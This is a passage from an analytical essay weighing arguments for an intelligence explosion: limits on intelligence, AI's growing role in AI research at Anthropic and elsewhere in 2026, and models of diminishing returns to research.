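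If the growth rate stopped rising, that would not be enough evidence to tell whether an intelligence explosion was nearly over or would go on to produce superintelligence. The process might have only just reached full automation, but it might also be close to the ceiling on intelligence.

### The infinite population of 2026

Thorstad warns that fast growth often flattens out. His main example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a 1960 paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to almost two thousand years of population estimates and forecast an infinite population in late 2026.

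That Friday has now passed. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the population was about 3 billion when the paper came out and has since passed 8 billion. The precise date was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. He doesn't seem to have believed in the infinity any more than Solomonoff did. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, he suggested that social, biological or ecological limits would act as a "people-stat", keeping population within bounds as a thermostat does temperature.

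The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecast's equation stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, halfway between publication and doomsday. On a simple hyperbola, population doubles each time the time left before doomsday halves. Starting from 3 billion in 1960, it should have reached roughly 5 billion in 1987, 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018. The world's population did reach 5 billion in 1987, but it has never come near 12 billion.

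Ord and Thorstad would draw different lessons from this. Ord holds that a model with an infinity in it can still succeed if it fits over a large range and explains the growth there. The 1960 curve, for example, gave a very good estimate of when the world would have 5 billion people. Thorstad stresses that nothing in the earlier data showed where the curve would stop fitting. He therefore asks those who predict an intelligence explosion for evidence that AI capability is growing fast now, and for a separate argument that it will keep growing fast through many orders of magnitude.

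Both are right, and the remaining disagreement is about whether superintelligence is more like the 5 billion or the 24 billion. We can't tell which from the growth curve alone. In the population case, the answer depended on why growth slowed. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The feedback loop weakened long before population reached any physical limit, so a high physical limit on intelligence doesn't guarantee that AI will get near it.

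Choosing to have fewer children also resembles the motivational defeaters that Chalmers sets aside. If von Foerster had added "absent defeaters" to his forecast, the fall in birth rates would not have counted against it, but it would still have been badly wrong about the size of the population.

The failed population forecast shows that a good fit over many centuries is weak evidence about the next few doublings if the cause of the growth might change. But it is only one example, and critics remember it because it failed so badly, so it doesn't show that AI progress will probably flatten before superintelligence.

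### What a quick superintelligence needs instead

Of the four conclusions, only the claim that capability will grow without limit needs an infinite scale of intelligence. A singularity in the strict sense also needs generation times that add up to a finite total. The claim that superintelligence will follow quickly needs two weaker premises instead. Any ceiling on intelligence must be far enough above human level to allow superintelligence, and growth must continue at a sufficient average speed until capability reaches that point. Either premise can fail while the other holds. Capability might grow quickly towards a ceiling only slightly above human level, or growth might become very slow while capability is still far below the ceiling.

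Neither premise specifies the shape of the curve. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold gain, that is between six and seven doublings, which fit into ten years if they average 18 months each. The doublings don't have to get shorter. Suppose the first takes six months and each later one takes 25% longer than the one before. Growth then slows throughout, yet capability passes a hundred times its starting level within seven and a half years. Ord makes a related point about danger. If automation made AI research run ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

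Critics can still argue that growth will slow much more sharply than this, or that the ceiling on intelligence is low. They would need evidence about research and the limits of minds, which the fact that temperature, space and speed are finite does not provide.

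## How far above humans the limit must lie

A limit on intelligence at the human level would rule out superhuman AI, and a limit slightly above it would still rule out superintelligence. Kevin Kelly raises both possibilities on The Technium, where he asks "Why can't we be at the maximum?" and then wonders whether the limit might be "only a short distance away from us".

### Whether evolution has reached the top

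Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound on intelligence. He doesn't explain why, but the idea seems to be that this would be a coincidence, because physics and the principles of computation set the bound, while human intelligence is just the level our ancestors happen to have reached so far.

However, if evolution had pushed intelligence up until it could go no further, it would be no coincidence that humans are at the limit. Evolution does sometimes reach physical limits. The rod cells in our eyes can respond to a single photon, the smallest amount of light there is to detect. Chalmers's reply therefore needs some reason to think that evolution hasn't reached the limit of intelligence too.

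One reason to think the limit lies above human intelligence is that the known constraints on brains have little to do with the nature of thinking. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) lists several: a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, brains use a lot of energy, neurons send signals slowly, wiring takes up a growing share of a larger brain, and the channels that produce nerve signals are unreliable. Sotala sees no obvious reason why more intelligence should stop being useful at the level these constraints allow.

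Most of these limits do not apply to machines. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Fast nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light in an optical fibre travels at about 70% of its speed in a vacuum (Sandberg, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, 2018) and covers some 300 kilometres in that time. A machine the size of a large building could therefore be at least as tightly coordinated as a brain.

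This doesn't show that a machine would make good use of the extra size and power. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people but aren't more intelligent. But human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, so a modest increase in size, together with better organisation, can make a large difference to intelligence.

If people were close to the point where more intelligence stops helping, its benefits should fade towards the top of the human range. Sotala cites a fifty-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people in which the benefits don't seem to fade. Among people in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter had earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. Among those selected as the top one in 10,000, 19% had. This is weak evidence about the limit, because patents also depend on careers and opportunities, and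 the study has no data from above the human range.

A biological limit on brains is therefore a poor guide to what machines can do. But the tasks themselves could also impose a limit, if some events are too unpredictable or some problems take too much computation, and that limit would apply to machines too.

### Limits on prediction

Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will achieve a goal. He divides expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation. An experienced firefighter uses pattern recognition to see that a fire is a typical garage fire and know at once what to do. In an unfamiliar situation, the firefighter uses mental simulation, for example by imagining a rescue harness attached in a certain way to judge whether it would injure someone.

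He finds room for improvement in both. People's mental simulations tend to involve only about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is limited, while computer models can already contain thousands of variables. In pattern recognition, software that analysed people's Facebook "likes" described their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. New knowledge also changes what can be predicted, as when modern meteorology replaced weather forecasting that was mostly guesswork.

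Sotala's best evidence about simulation comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Forecasters gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile launch, and the organisers scored them on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. After a year the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 65% and 57% every time. By the end of the second year the best scored 0.07, equivalent to 81%. They were also as accurate 300 days ahead as the others were 100 days ahead.

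But these "superforecasters" are people, so although their success shows that most people are below the limit, it doesn't show that the best are. The results for teams are more relevant. Forecasters who shared information did better than equally trained forecasters working alone, by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year, even though team members had to read much of the same material and could share it only in writing. An AI that pursued many lines of enquiry at once could avoid much of this repeated reading and writing.

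Sotala accepts that prediction has limits. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the initial measurements grow over time. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by only about twenty days, and the next thousandfold improvement would add another twenty. Long-range political forecasting may be similarly limited, since Tetlock found in an earlier study that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

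In such fields, even a superintelligence might be hardly better than we are at predicting what will happen in ten years. Sotala answers that it wouldn't have to be. Good players of most games can't work out a winning plan before the first move, but they respond better than their opponents as the game develops. This is a convincing reason to expect that AI can outperform people, but it gives no estimate of how far. Sotala's revised paper accordingly concludes only that AI could "substantially improve on human intelligence".

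### Problems that grow exponentially harder

Some problems get harder so fast as they grow that extra intelligence might hardly help. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to find the best route quickly for every list. The writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold have both used difficulties of this kind to argue that AI will not leave people far behind. Gwern Branwen, who disagrees, reconstructs the reasoning in *Complexity no Bar to AI*:

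1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are of this hard kind.
2. Such tasks are solvable only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

The third step is correct for some problems. Suppose people can solve problems up to size 50, and an AI uses the same method but computes faster by a constant factor.

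| How the work grows with size *n* | People | AI, 1,000 times faster | AI, 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to *n* | 50 | 50,000 | 50,000,000 |
| With the square, *n*² | 50 | about 1,600 | 50,000 |
| Doubling with each added item, 2ⁿ | 50 | 60 | 70 |

Branwen replies that efficient code, specialised chips and more computers can give an AI a very large constant factor. That is a good answer in the first two rows, but in the last row, where the objection is meant to apply, a millionfold advantage only takes the AI from 50 to 70.

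His reply to the first step is stronger. Problems are exponentially hard when the answer must be exact even in the worst case, which people rarely need in practice. Programs have found the shortest possible route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Chess and Go have the same kind of complexity, and Myhrvold himself mentions that AI plays both at a superhuman level.

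Branwen also argues that small advantages can bring large rewards. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had an Elo rating 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's highest, which implies an expected score of about 94% against him. If we treat every game as a win or a loss, the program would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. This matters for what AI could do to its competitors, but it doesn't show that there is room for superintelligence, because even a slight edge can win almost every match.

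Naam also applies the argument to designing AI. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only about 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen objects that the AI could copy itself and so produce a mind just as intelligent. He adds that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computation, whereas an AI could use more for each further gain. On those assumptions, progress requires increasing amounts of computation but doesn't reach a limit.

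The complexity argument still supports the claim that some problems may have no shortcut, even an approximate one, and that no intelligence will get far with large versions of them. To conclude from this that the limit lies near the human level, Naam and Myhrvold would have to show that such problems make up most intellectual work.

### A maximum that no computer can reach

Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal measure averages an agent's expected performance over all environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and produces a score between 0 and 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it because it would need infinite computation.

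On this measure intelligence has an upper bound, and Hutter uses games to show what that might mean. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect strategy is easy to learn, and nothing can play better than someone who knows it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but it takes so much computation that programs can only get closer to it. Human chess players turned out to be well below the best achievable play.

So the existence of a maximum leaves Kelly's question open, because people might score 0.01 or 0.99. Hutter suspects that we are far from the top. He sees no good argument that humans are close even to the biological maximum, and finds it plausible to extrapolate from worms to dogs to people and beyond. He doubts that we are already nearly optimal at achieving our goals, but "cannot rule out" the possibility. If we were, more advanced minds would differ from ours only in speed and in the information available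 to them, and we could follow what they did by watching a recording in slow motion.

Even a small difference on Hutter's scale might decide which of two agents survives or gains power. As with the chess match, this makes a low limit less reassuring but doesn't show that the limit is higher.

### Physical limits and nearer ceilings

Thorstad is sceptical about an intelligence explosion partly because of physical and financial constraints. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, fitting ever more transistors into the same space is expensive, physically difficult and energy-intensive, so progress might eventually slow.

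The ultimate physical limits on computing are a long way off. Sandberg puts the theoretical maximum for a one-kilogram computer at about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, though its matter would then resemble a small piece of the Big Bang. Components made of ordinary matter start to break up if they switch more than about 10¹⁵ times a second, which is still roughly 100,000 times faster than current computers switch. However, Vinding points out in *The future of growth* that engineering and economics probably impose much lower limits than fundamental physics does, that silicon transistors are already close to their limits, and that it isn't clear what could replace them.

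Faster switching also isn't the same as greater intelligence. In the last row of the table above, a 100,000-fold gain would raise the size of the largest solvable problem from 50 to about 67. Communication and sensing also have less room to improve than computing speed. Sandberg notes that communication already runs at nearly the speed of light, and that very fast sensors receive too little light or sound in each instant to get a clear signal.

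An AI could also stop improving long before it reached any limit on intelligence itself. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling. The last column of this table adds what it would take to get past each one.

| Ceiling | Why it might stop progress | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict chaotic events | Nothing |
| Resources | The solar system has only one star | Slow expansion to other stars |
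| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | A different kind of computer |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may use computation far less well than something else could | A different kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Data on many skills is scarce, especially on those that people can't put into words | Practice, experiments or new records |
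| Starting point | The first self-improving AI may have flaws that hold back its successors | Starting again with another system |

The lowest of these ceilings sets the limit at any given time. The ceiling set by training data is perhaps the most likely to be near the human level, since so much of the data records what people already know how to do. But the last four ceilings belong to particular technologies, which people or machines might replace. Evidence that large language models will level off would therefore be a reason to expect a delay, possibly a long one, but not to think that people are near the maximum.

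### Results beyond the best human work

The most direct way to tell whether people are at the maximum is to look for work that surpasses theirs. At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The system had the same five hours as the students. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison, said the company had not trained any model specifically for the contest and the hardest problem took nine submissions. Google's system solved only 10 problems, but they included one that no human team solved, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*.

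This shows that the best student teams are not at the limit of what anyone can program in five hours. It shows much less about how far away the limit is, because the maximum score is 12. The problem setters also knew how to solve the problems, so none was beyond human ability given enough time.

Open research problems are a better test, since nobody knows the answer in advance. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two in theoretical physics. Specialists had not managed to solve them, but that doesn't prove that they never would have.

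Go gives a better idea of how much room there can be above the best humans. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by 2018 a person and a program playing as a team did no better than the program alone, because even the best human players were too far behind to add anything useful.

These results don't justify conclusions about all intellectual work. In programming contests, Go and theoretical physics, a computer or an expert can usually tell whether an attempt has succeeded, and current AI is much less impressive at some tasks where that is difficult. There is no comparable evidence that AI outperforms the best humans at long-range political forecasting or choosing a research direction. AI may not have caught up with humans at those tasks yet, or the tasks may leave less room to do better than humans.

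### How much room is enough

For superhuman AI to be possible, the limit on performance only has to be slightly above the best humans. If the best humans scored 60 on every task and the maximum were 65, an AI that scored 62 on all of them would be superhuman. It could tie with people on a few tasks, as it must in tic-tac-toe, because the definition requires superiority only in *nearly* all intellectual work. The claim that superhuman AI will exist soon requires the same small gap, but it also requires that today's hardware, algorithms and data, or replacements that arrive soon, be good enough to reach that level.

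Superintelligence requires much more room above the human level. Besides Chalmers's comparison with a mouse, Thorstad quotes two AI researchers, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Superintelligence can follow quickly only if none of Ord's nearer ceilings holds AI below that level for long. Some of the room could come from speed and numbers instead of better thinking, although this would help least with chaotic events and problems that have no shortcut. Capability can grow without limit only if there is no permanent ceiling, which is very hard to believe given the physical limits on computation.

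The evidence that the limit lies at least a little above humans is much stronger than the evidence that it lies far above them. In chess, Go and some other fields, AI has already shown that the best humans are not at the maximum. We still don't know whether the limit is only slightly higher, and neither the argument from evolution nor the results of 2025 and 2026 can settle that.

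## Whether AI must improve itself

Even if AI could be much more intelligent than the best humans, someone or something has to improve it to that point. In the arguments of Good and Chalmers, AI does this itself, by designing better machines. But people have done most of the work of improving AI so far, and in principle they could continue until AI was well past them.

Whether AI already improves itself depends on the definition. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that no such system exists yet. Under a broader definition that lets people do part of the work, self-improvement is already under way.

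### The software loop

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they add to the effective workforce of the company that runs them, and the larger workforce then produces better AI. Older technologies have had similar loops. Better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. AI may differ in how much of the work it could do. As it takes over more tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the research.

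The AI workforce can grow through better software, meaning data, algorithms, code and working methods, or through better hardware. If a team finds a way to run its model with half the computation, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips almost at once. Designing a chip that is twice as fast would also allow more copies, but manufacturing the chips and installing them in data centres typically takes years. Software feedback is therefore much faster, though a long training run can still take three months or more. AI could also speed up hardware improvements by helping to design chips and perhaps by controlling robots that make them.

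Chan and colleagues think companies may automate AI research before most other work. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's.

### How large the workforce could be

Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts of up to eight hours, which is one working day for a person. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for the 500,000 being ten times too high or too low, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

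The estimate assumes that AI has reached expert level at research and costs about as much to run as today's systems. If an expert-level model needed a hundred times as many tokens for a day's work, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000, which is still far more than the thousands of researchers such a company employs. The calculation also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, which would leave none for its customers.

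More importantly, it measures labour, not results. The copies would have to share the computing power available for experiments and might duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues also point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

Such a workforce would keep growing even if AI research got no faster. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. At those rates, the same budget would pay for a hundred times as many researchers after somewhere between eight months and just over two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. (Some of the fall in price came from cheaper hardware, so software alone would take longer.)

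### Routes without a closed loop

Even if AI contributed nothing to AI research, perhaps because a law forbade it, people could still get from human-level to superhuman AI by extending whatever method had reached human level. They would also have more computing power. According to figures from Genewein and colleagues, better hardware and higher spending together multiply computing power by almost four each year, not counting improvements in algorithms.

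People can also speed up progress without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged, although one of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration. The cause is hard to isolate, since developers also began to use more reinforcement learning in training and more computation when running models, according to Epoch AI. But automated coding is an unlikely explanation, because Claude still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code before February 2025.

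Once human-level AI exists, its owners can run it faster or run more copies of it without designing a more intelligent system. Two million expert-level copies, the low end of Chan and colleagues' range, would outnumber a group of 20,000 experts a hundred to one. The copies might therefore meet Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, provided they could coordinate well and didn't all share the same blind spots.

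William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that technology could advance very rapidly even without a software explosion. Human research effort grows by only a few per cent a year, but AI's can multiply every year if people just keep buying chips and improving algorithms as they do now. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do, and its contribution grows tenfold a year, matching the growth in effective computing power that Genewein and colleagues report. After two years AI does as much research as people, which doubles the total. After four years the total is about a hundred times what it was at the start.

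In this example, AI never speeds up its own growth. But the starting figure of 1% is invented, and tenfold growth depends partly on spending that can't rise so steeply for long. A hundred times the effort is also likely to produce less than a hundred times the results. The argument is about technology in general, so it would need a further step to show that superintelligence comes quickly.

### Fast is not the same as accelerating

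Suppose AI makes AI research five times as fast, and later models don't increase this speed-up. Five years of progress at today's pace then take one year, but progress doesn't accelerate after the initial jump. The table compares this with a feedback loop that starts at today's pace and doubles the pace every year. The entries are total progress, in years of progress at today's pace.

| Calendar years | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
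|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| One fivefold speed-up | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Pace doubles every year | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |

The single speed-up stays ahead of the feedback loop for almost four and a half years. If superintelligence were twenty years away at today's pace, it would arrive after four years with the single speed-up and slightly later with the feedback loop. If it were a hundred years away, it would arrive after twenty years with the single speed-up and less than seven with the feedback loop. So the further away superintelligence is, the more a quick arrival depends on acceleration.

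However, a fivefold speed-up fades unless research labour keeps growing, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. This effect could be very large. In Chan and colleagues' model, using their average of existing estimates, the same research effort yields about half the percentage gain once software is twice as good. A single fivefold boost has therefore worn off by the time software is five times as good as it would otherwise have been. That is about 2.3 doublings, and software has recently been doubling the efficiency of training every four and a half months, so the whole boost is worth only about ten months of progress.

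The middle row of the table therefore requires research effort to keep growing faster than it used to. Better AI could produce that growth through a feedback loop. Otherwise, the growth has to come from another source, such as companies that keep buying chips to run more copies of the AI.

### Where the loop can start

Chalmers points out that the feedback loop could begin with AI systems below human level. To start the loop, a system needs enough ability to improve AI, and it could have that while being worse than people at law, medicine and most other things. This follows from his version of the argument in terms of a self-amplifying capacity, which doesn't mention general intelligence.

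AI could also begin to speed up its own improvement before AI research is fully automated. METR (2026) objected that in its February risk report, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before that point. Anthropic's June essay does consider such a case, in which Claude never learns to judge which research is worth doing and people spend most of their time on this last, single-digit percentage of the work. Each person would then direct far more research than before, and Anthropic expects the gains to compound.

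If people kept 5% of the work and AI did the other 95% instantly, a project could finish up to twenty times faster. Any further speed-up would require shrinking the human share. Very fast progress therefore doesn't require full automation, though full automation matters for how long progress can keep accelerating.

### How much AI research AI does in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, and the company's October securities filing gives over 90% for September. The May figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It may be slightly too low, because some of the remaining lines are also machine-generated. It doesn't measure who decides what the code should do. Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times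 as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, tries to cover research as a whole. Its main result, reported by Chan and colleagues, is that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's research and development while people supervised only at a high level, up from 1% in March. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the starting share as under 1% in February and describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement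 to full autonomy.

The 26% is the share of work that AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AI is at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. A rise from 1% to 26% in half a year is striking even if the ratings are rough, but they were produced by Anthropic's own model, which might consistently overrate its own part. The share of tasks also doesn't measure AI's contribution to progress, since the few decisions that people still make could matter more than everything else.

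Anthropic has tested some of those decisions. It chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A Claude model that could see how each session turned out then compared the AI's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the AI's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the AI's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows that AI's judgement is improving, but not that AI chooses research directions better than Anthropic's researchers do.

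In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two human researchers who spent about a week on it. The agents designed every experiment themselves and used about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

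Other companies have been less specific. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI says it uses AI assistance "in practically all parts of the company", and Google says it does so in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. The paper also cites a figure from Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code. These statements show how widely staff use AI, but not how much of the research AI does or how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

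METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace comes closest to measuring how much AI's help speeds up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on the estimate and interviewed about fifteen employees. They are confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speed-up. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the present speed-up to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the main estimate falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

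By Cotra's rough reasoning, if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. AI gets better through better methods and through more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and only the methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power stays the same, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra puts today's speedup of researchers at perhaps tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

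Estimates differ on how much labour must speed up to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, while an earlier Anthropic estimate implies about fortyfold. A survey in which employees say they are four times as productive could therefore mean that AI progress has nearly doubled or that it has hardly changed.

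### What is left without self-improvement

The claim that superhuman AI will exist would lose little support if people did all AI research from now on. Human researchers brought AI most of the way to its present level, and they would only have to extend their methods.

Without AI's help in research, the claim that superhuman intelligence will exist soon would be weaker, but not by much if "soon" means within decades. If Anthropic's progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would still run at about 1.2 times the old pace. A level of capability three years away at the current pace would then be five years away. This assumes that human research stays as productive as it has been. Any further acceleration from AI would also be lost.

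Without self-improvement, it is much harder to argue that superintelligence will soon follow human-level AI, because Good and Chalmers both rely mainly on machines designing better machines. Three possibilities remain: that many fast copies of a human-level system amount to a superintelligence, that computing power keeps growing quickly enough for people to close the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, or that this gap is small. Any of these could be true, and together they give some support to a takeoff lasting decades. They give much less support to one lasting months, unless superintelligence needs little more than a large number of copies.

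The claim that AI capability will grow without limit is weakened most if AI does not improve itself, because people would then have to keep finding improvements forever, even to machines far more intelligent than themselves.

In late 2026, the more defensible objection to the self-improvement assumption is that AI's contribution to AI research will stay too small, or too dependent on people, to sustain an acceleration. Critics can no longer plausibly deny that AI contributes at all.

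## Whether research must keep paying off and bottlenecks must give way

Even if AI did all AI research, it might improve slowly, because each advance might take much more research than the last. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom expresses this as a ratio, which Thorstad discusses:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If a system designs its own improvements, optimization power rises with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months.

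Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, once people have emulated one brain, they could soon speed up the emulation by representing its neurons in less detail. An AI that has learned from a small database could then learn from the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds both examples plausible but objects that quick early gains needn't continue, as he also does to Chalmers's Turing example. Bostrom concedes that improvements to emulations may soon bring diminishing returns.

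### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

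Thorstad's most relevant example is computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Chips kept improving at the usual pace only because the industry put far more labour and capital into research. He doesn't expect AIs that do research to escape this problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

The researcher Carl Shulman has a good reply to the chip example in a podcast interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. While the industry's need for research labour grew eighteenfold (about four doublings), computing power grew about a millionfold (about twenty doublings). Faster chips didn't create more human engineers, but they would allow more AI engineers to run, so the supply of AI engineers would have grown far faster than the need for them.

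This makes Thorstad's figure evidence for acceleration, at least for chips in the past. But the eighteenfold figure counts spending on equipment as well as labour. Chan and colleagues point out that returns are lower if only labour increases, as it would with a sudden supply of AI researchers. Chips may also be a poor guide to AI software. Still, Shulman's reply shows that a critic must establish that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI can add researchers, not only that it grows.

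### When automated research accelerates

Economists have an equation for this race, which both Ord and Chan and colleagues apply to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra labour helps. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

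Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed amount of computing power, C. If A measures how efficiently the software uses computation, doubling A allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same chips. Research labour is then C × A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, so that the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is the *returns to research effort*. If effort grows steadily, each doubling of cumulative effort brings r doublings of software efficiency. When r is exactly 1, the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and growth is exponential.

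Here r always means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses the same letter for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, and they usually differ elsewhere. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

Ord also observes that this equation really models a labour explosion, because A determines how many researchers can run, not how clever they are. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve very little. But AI that could also make itself more intelligent might progress faster than the equation implies.

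### Diminishing returns without a standstill

To see how much r matters, suppose that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

| β | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 45 months | 67 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | the same | 60 months | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 100 months | 32 years |
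| 1.2 | 0.5 | 52% longer | 60 years | about 3,900 years |

In the row for 0.8, diminishing returns delay the gain but don't prevent it. A thousandfold improvement takes a little over eight years, which is quick by Chalmers's standard of decades. In the row for 0.5, the same improvement takes most of a lifetime. r matters more the further software has to improve.

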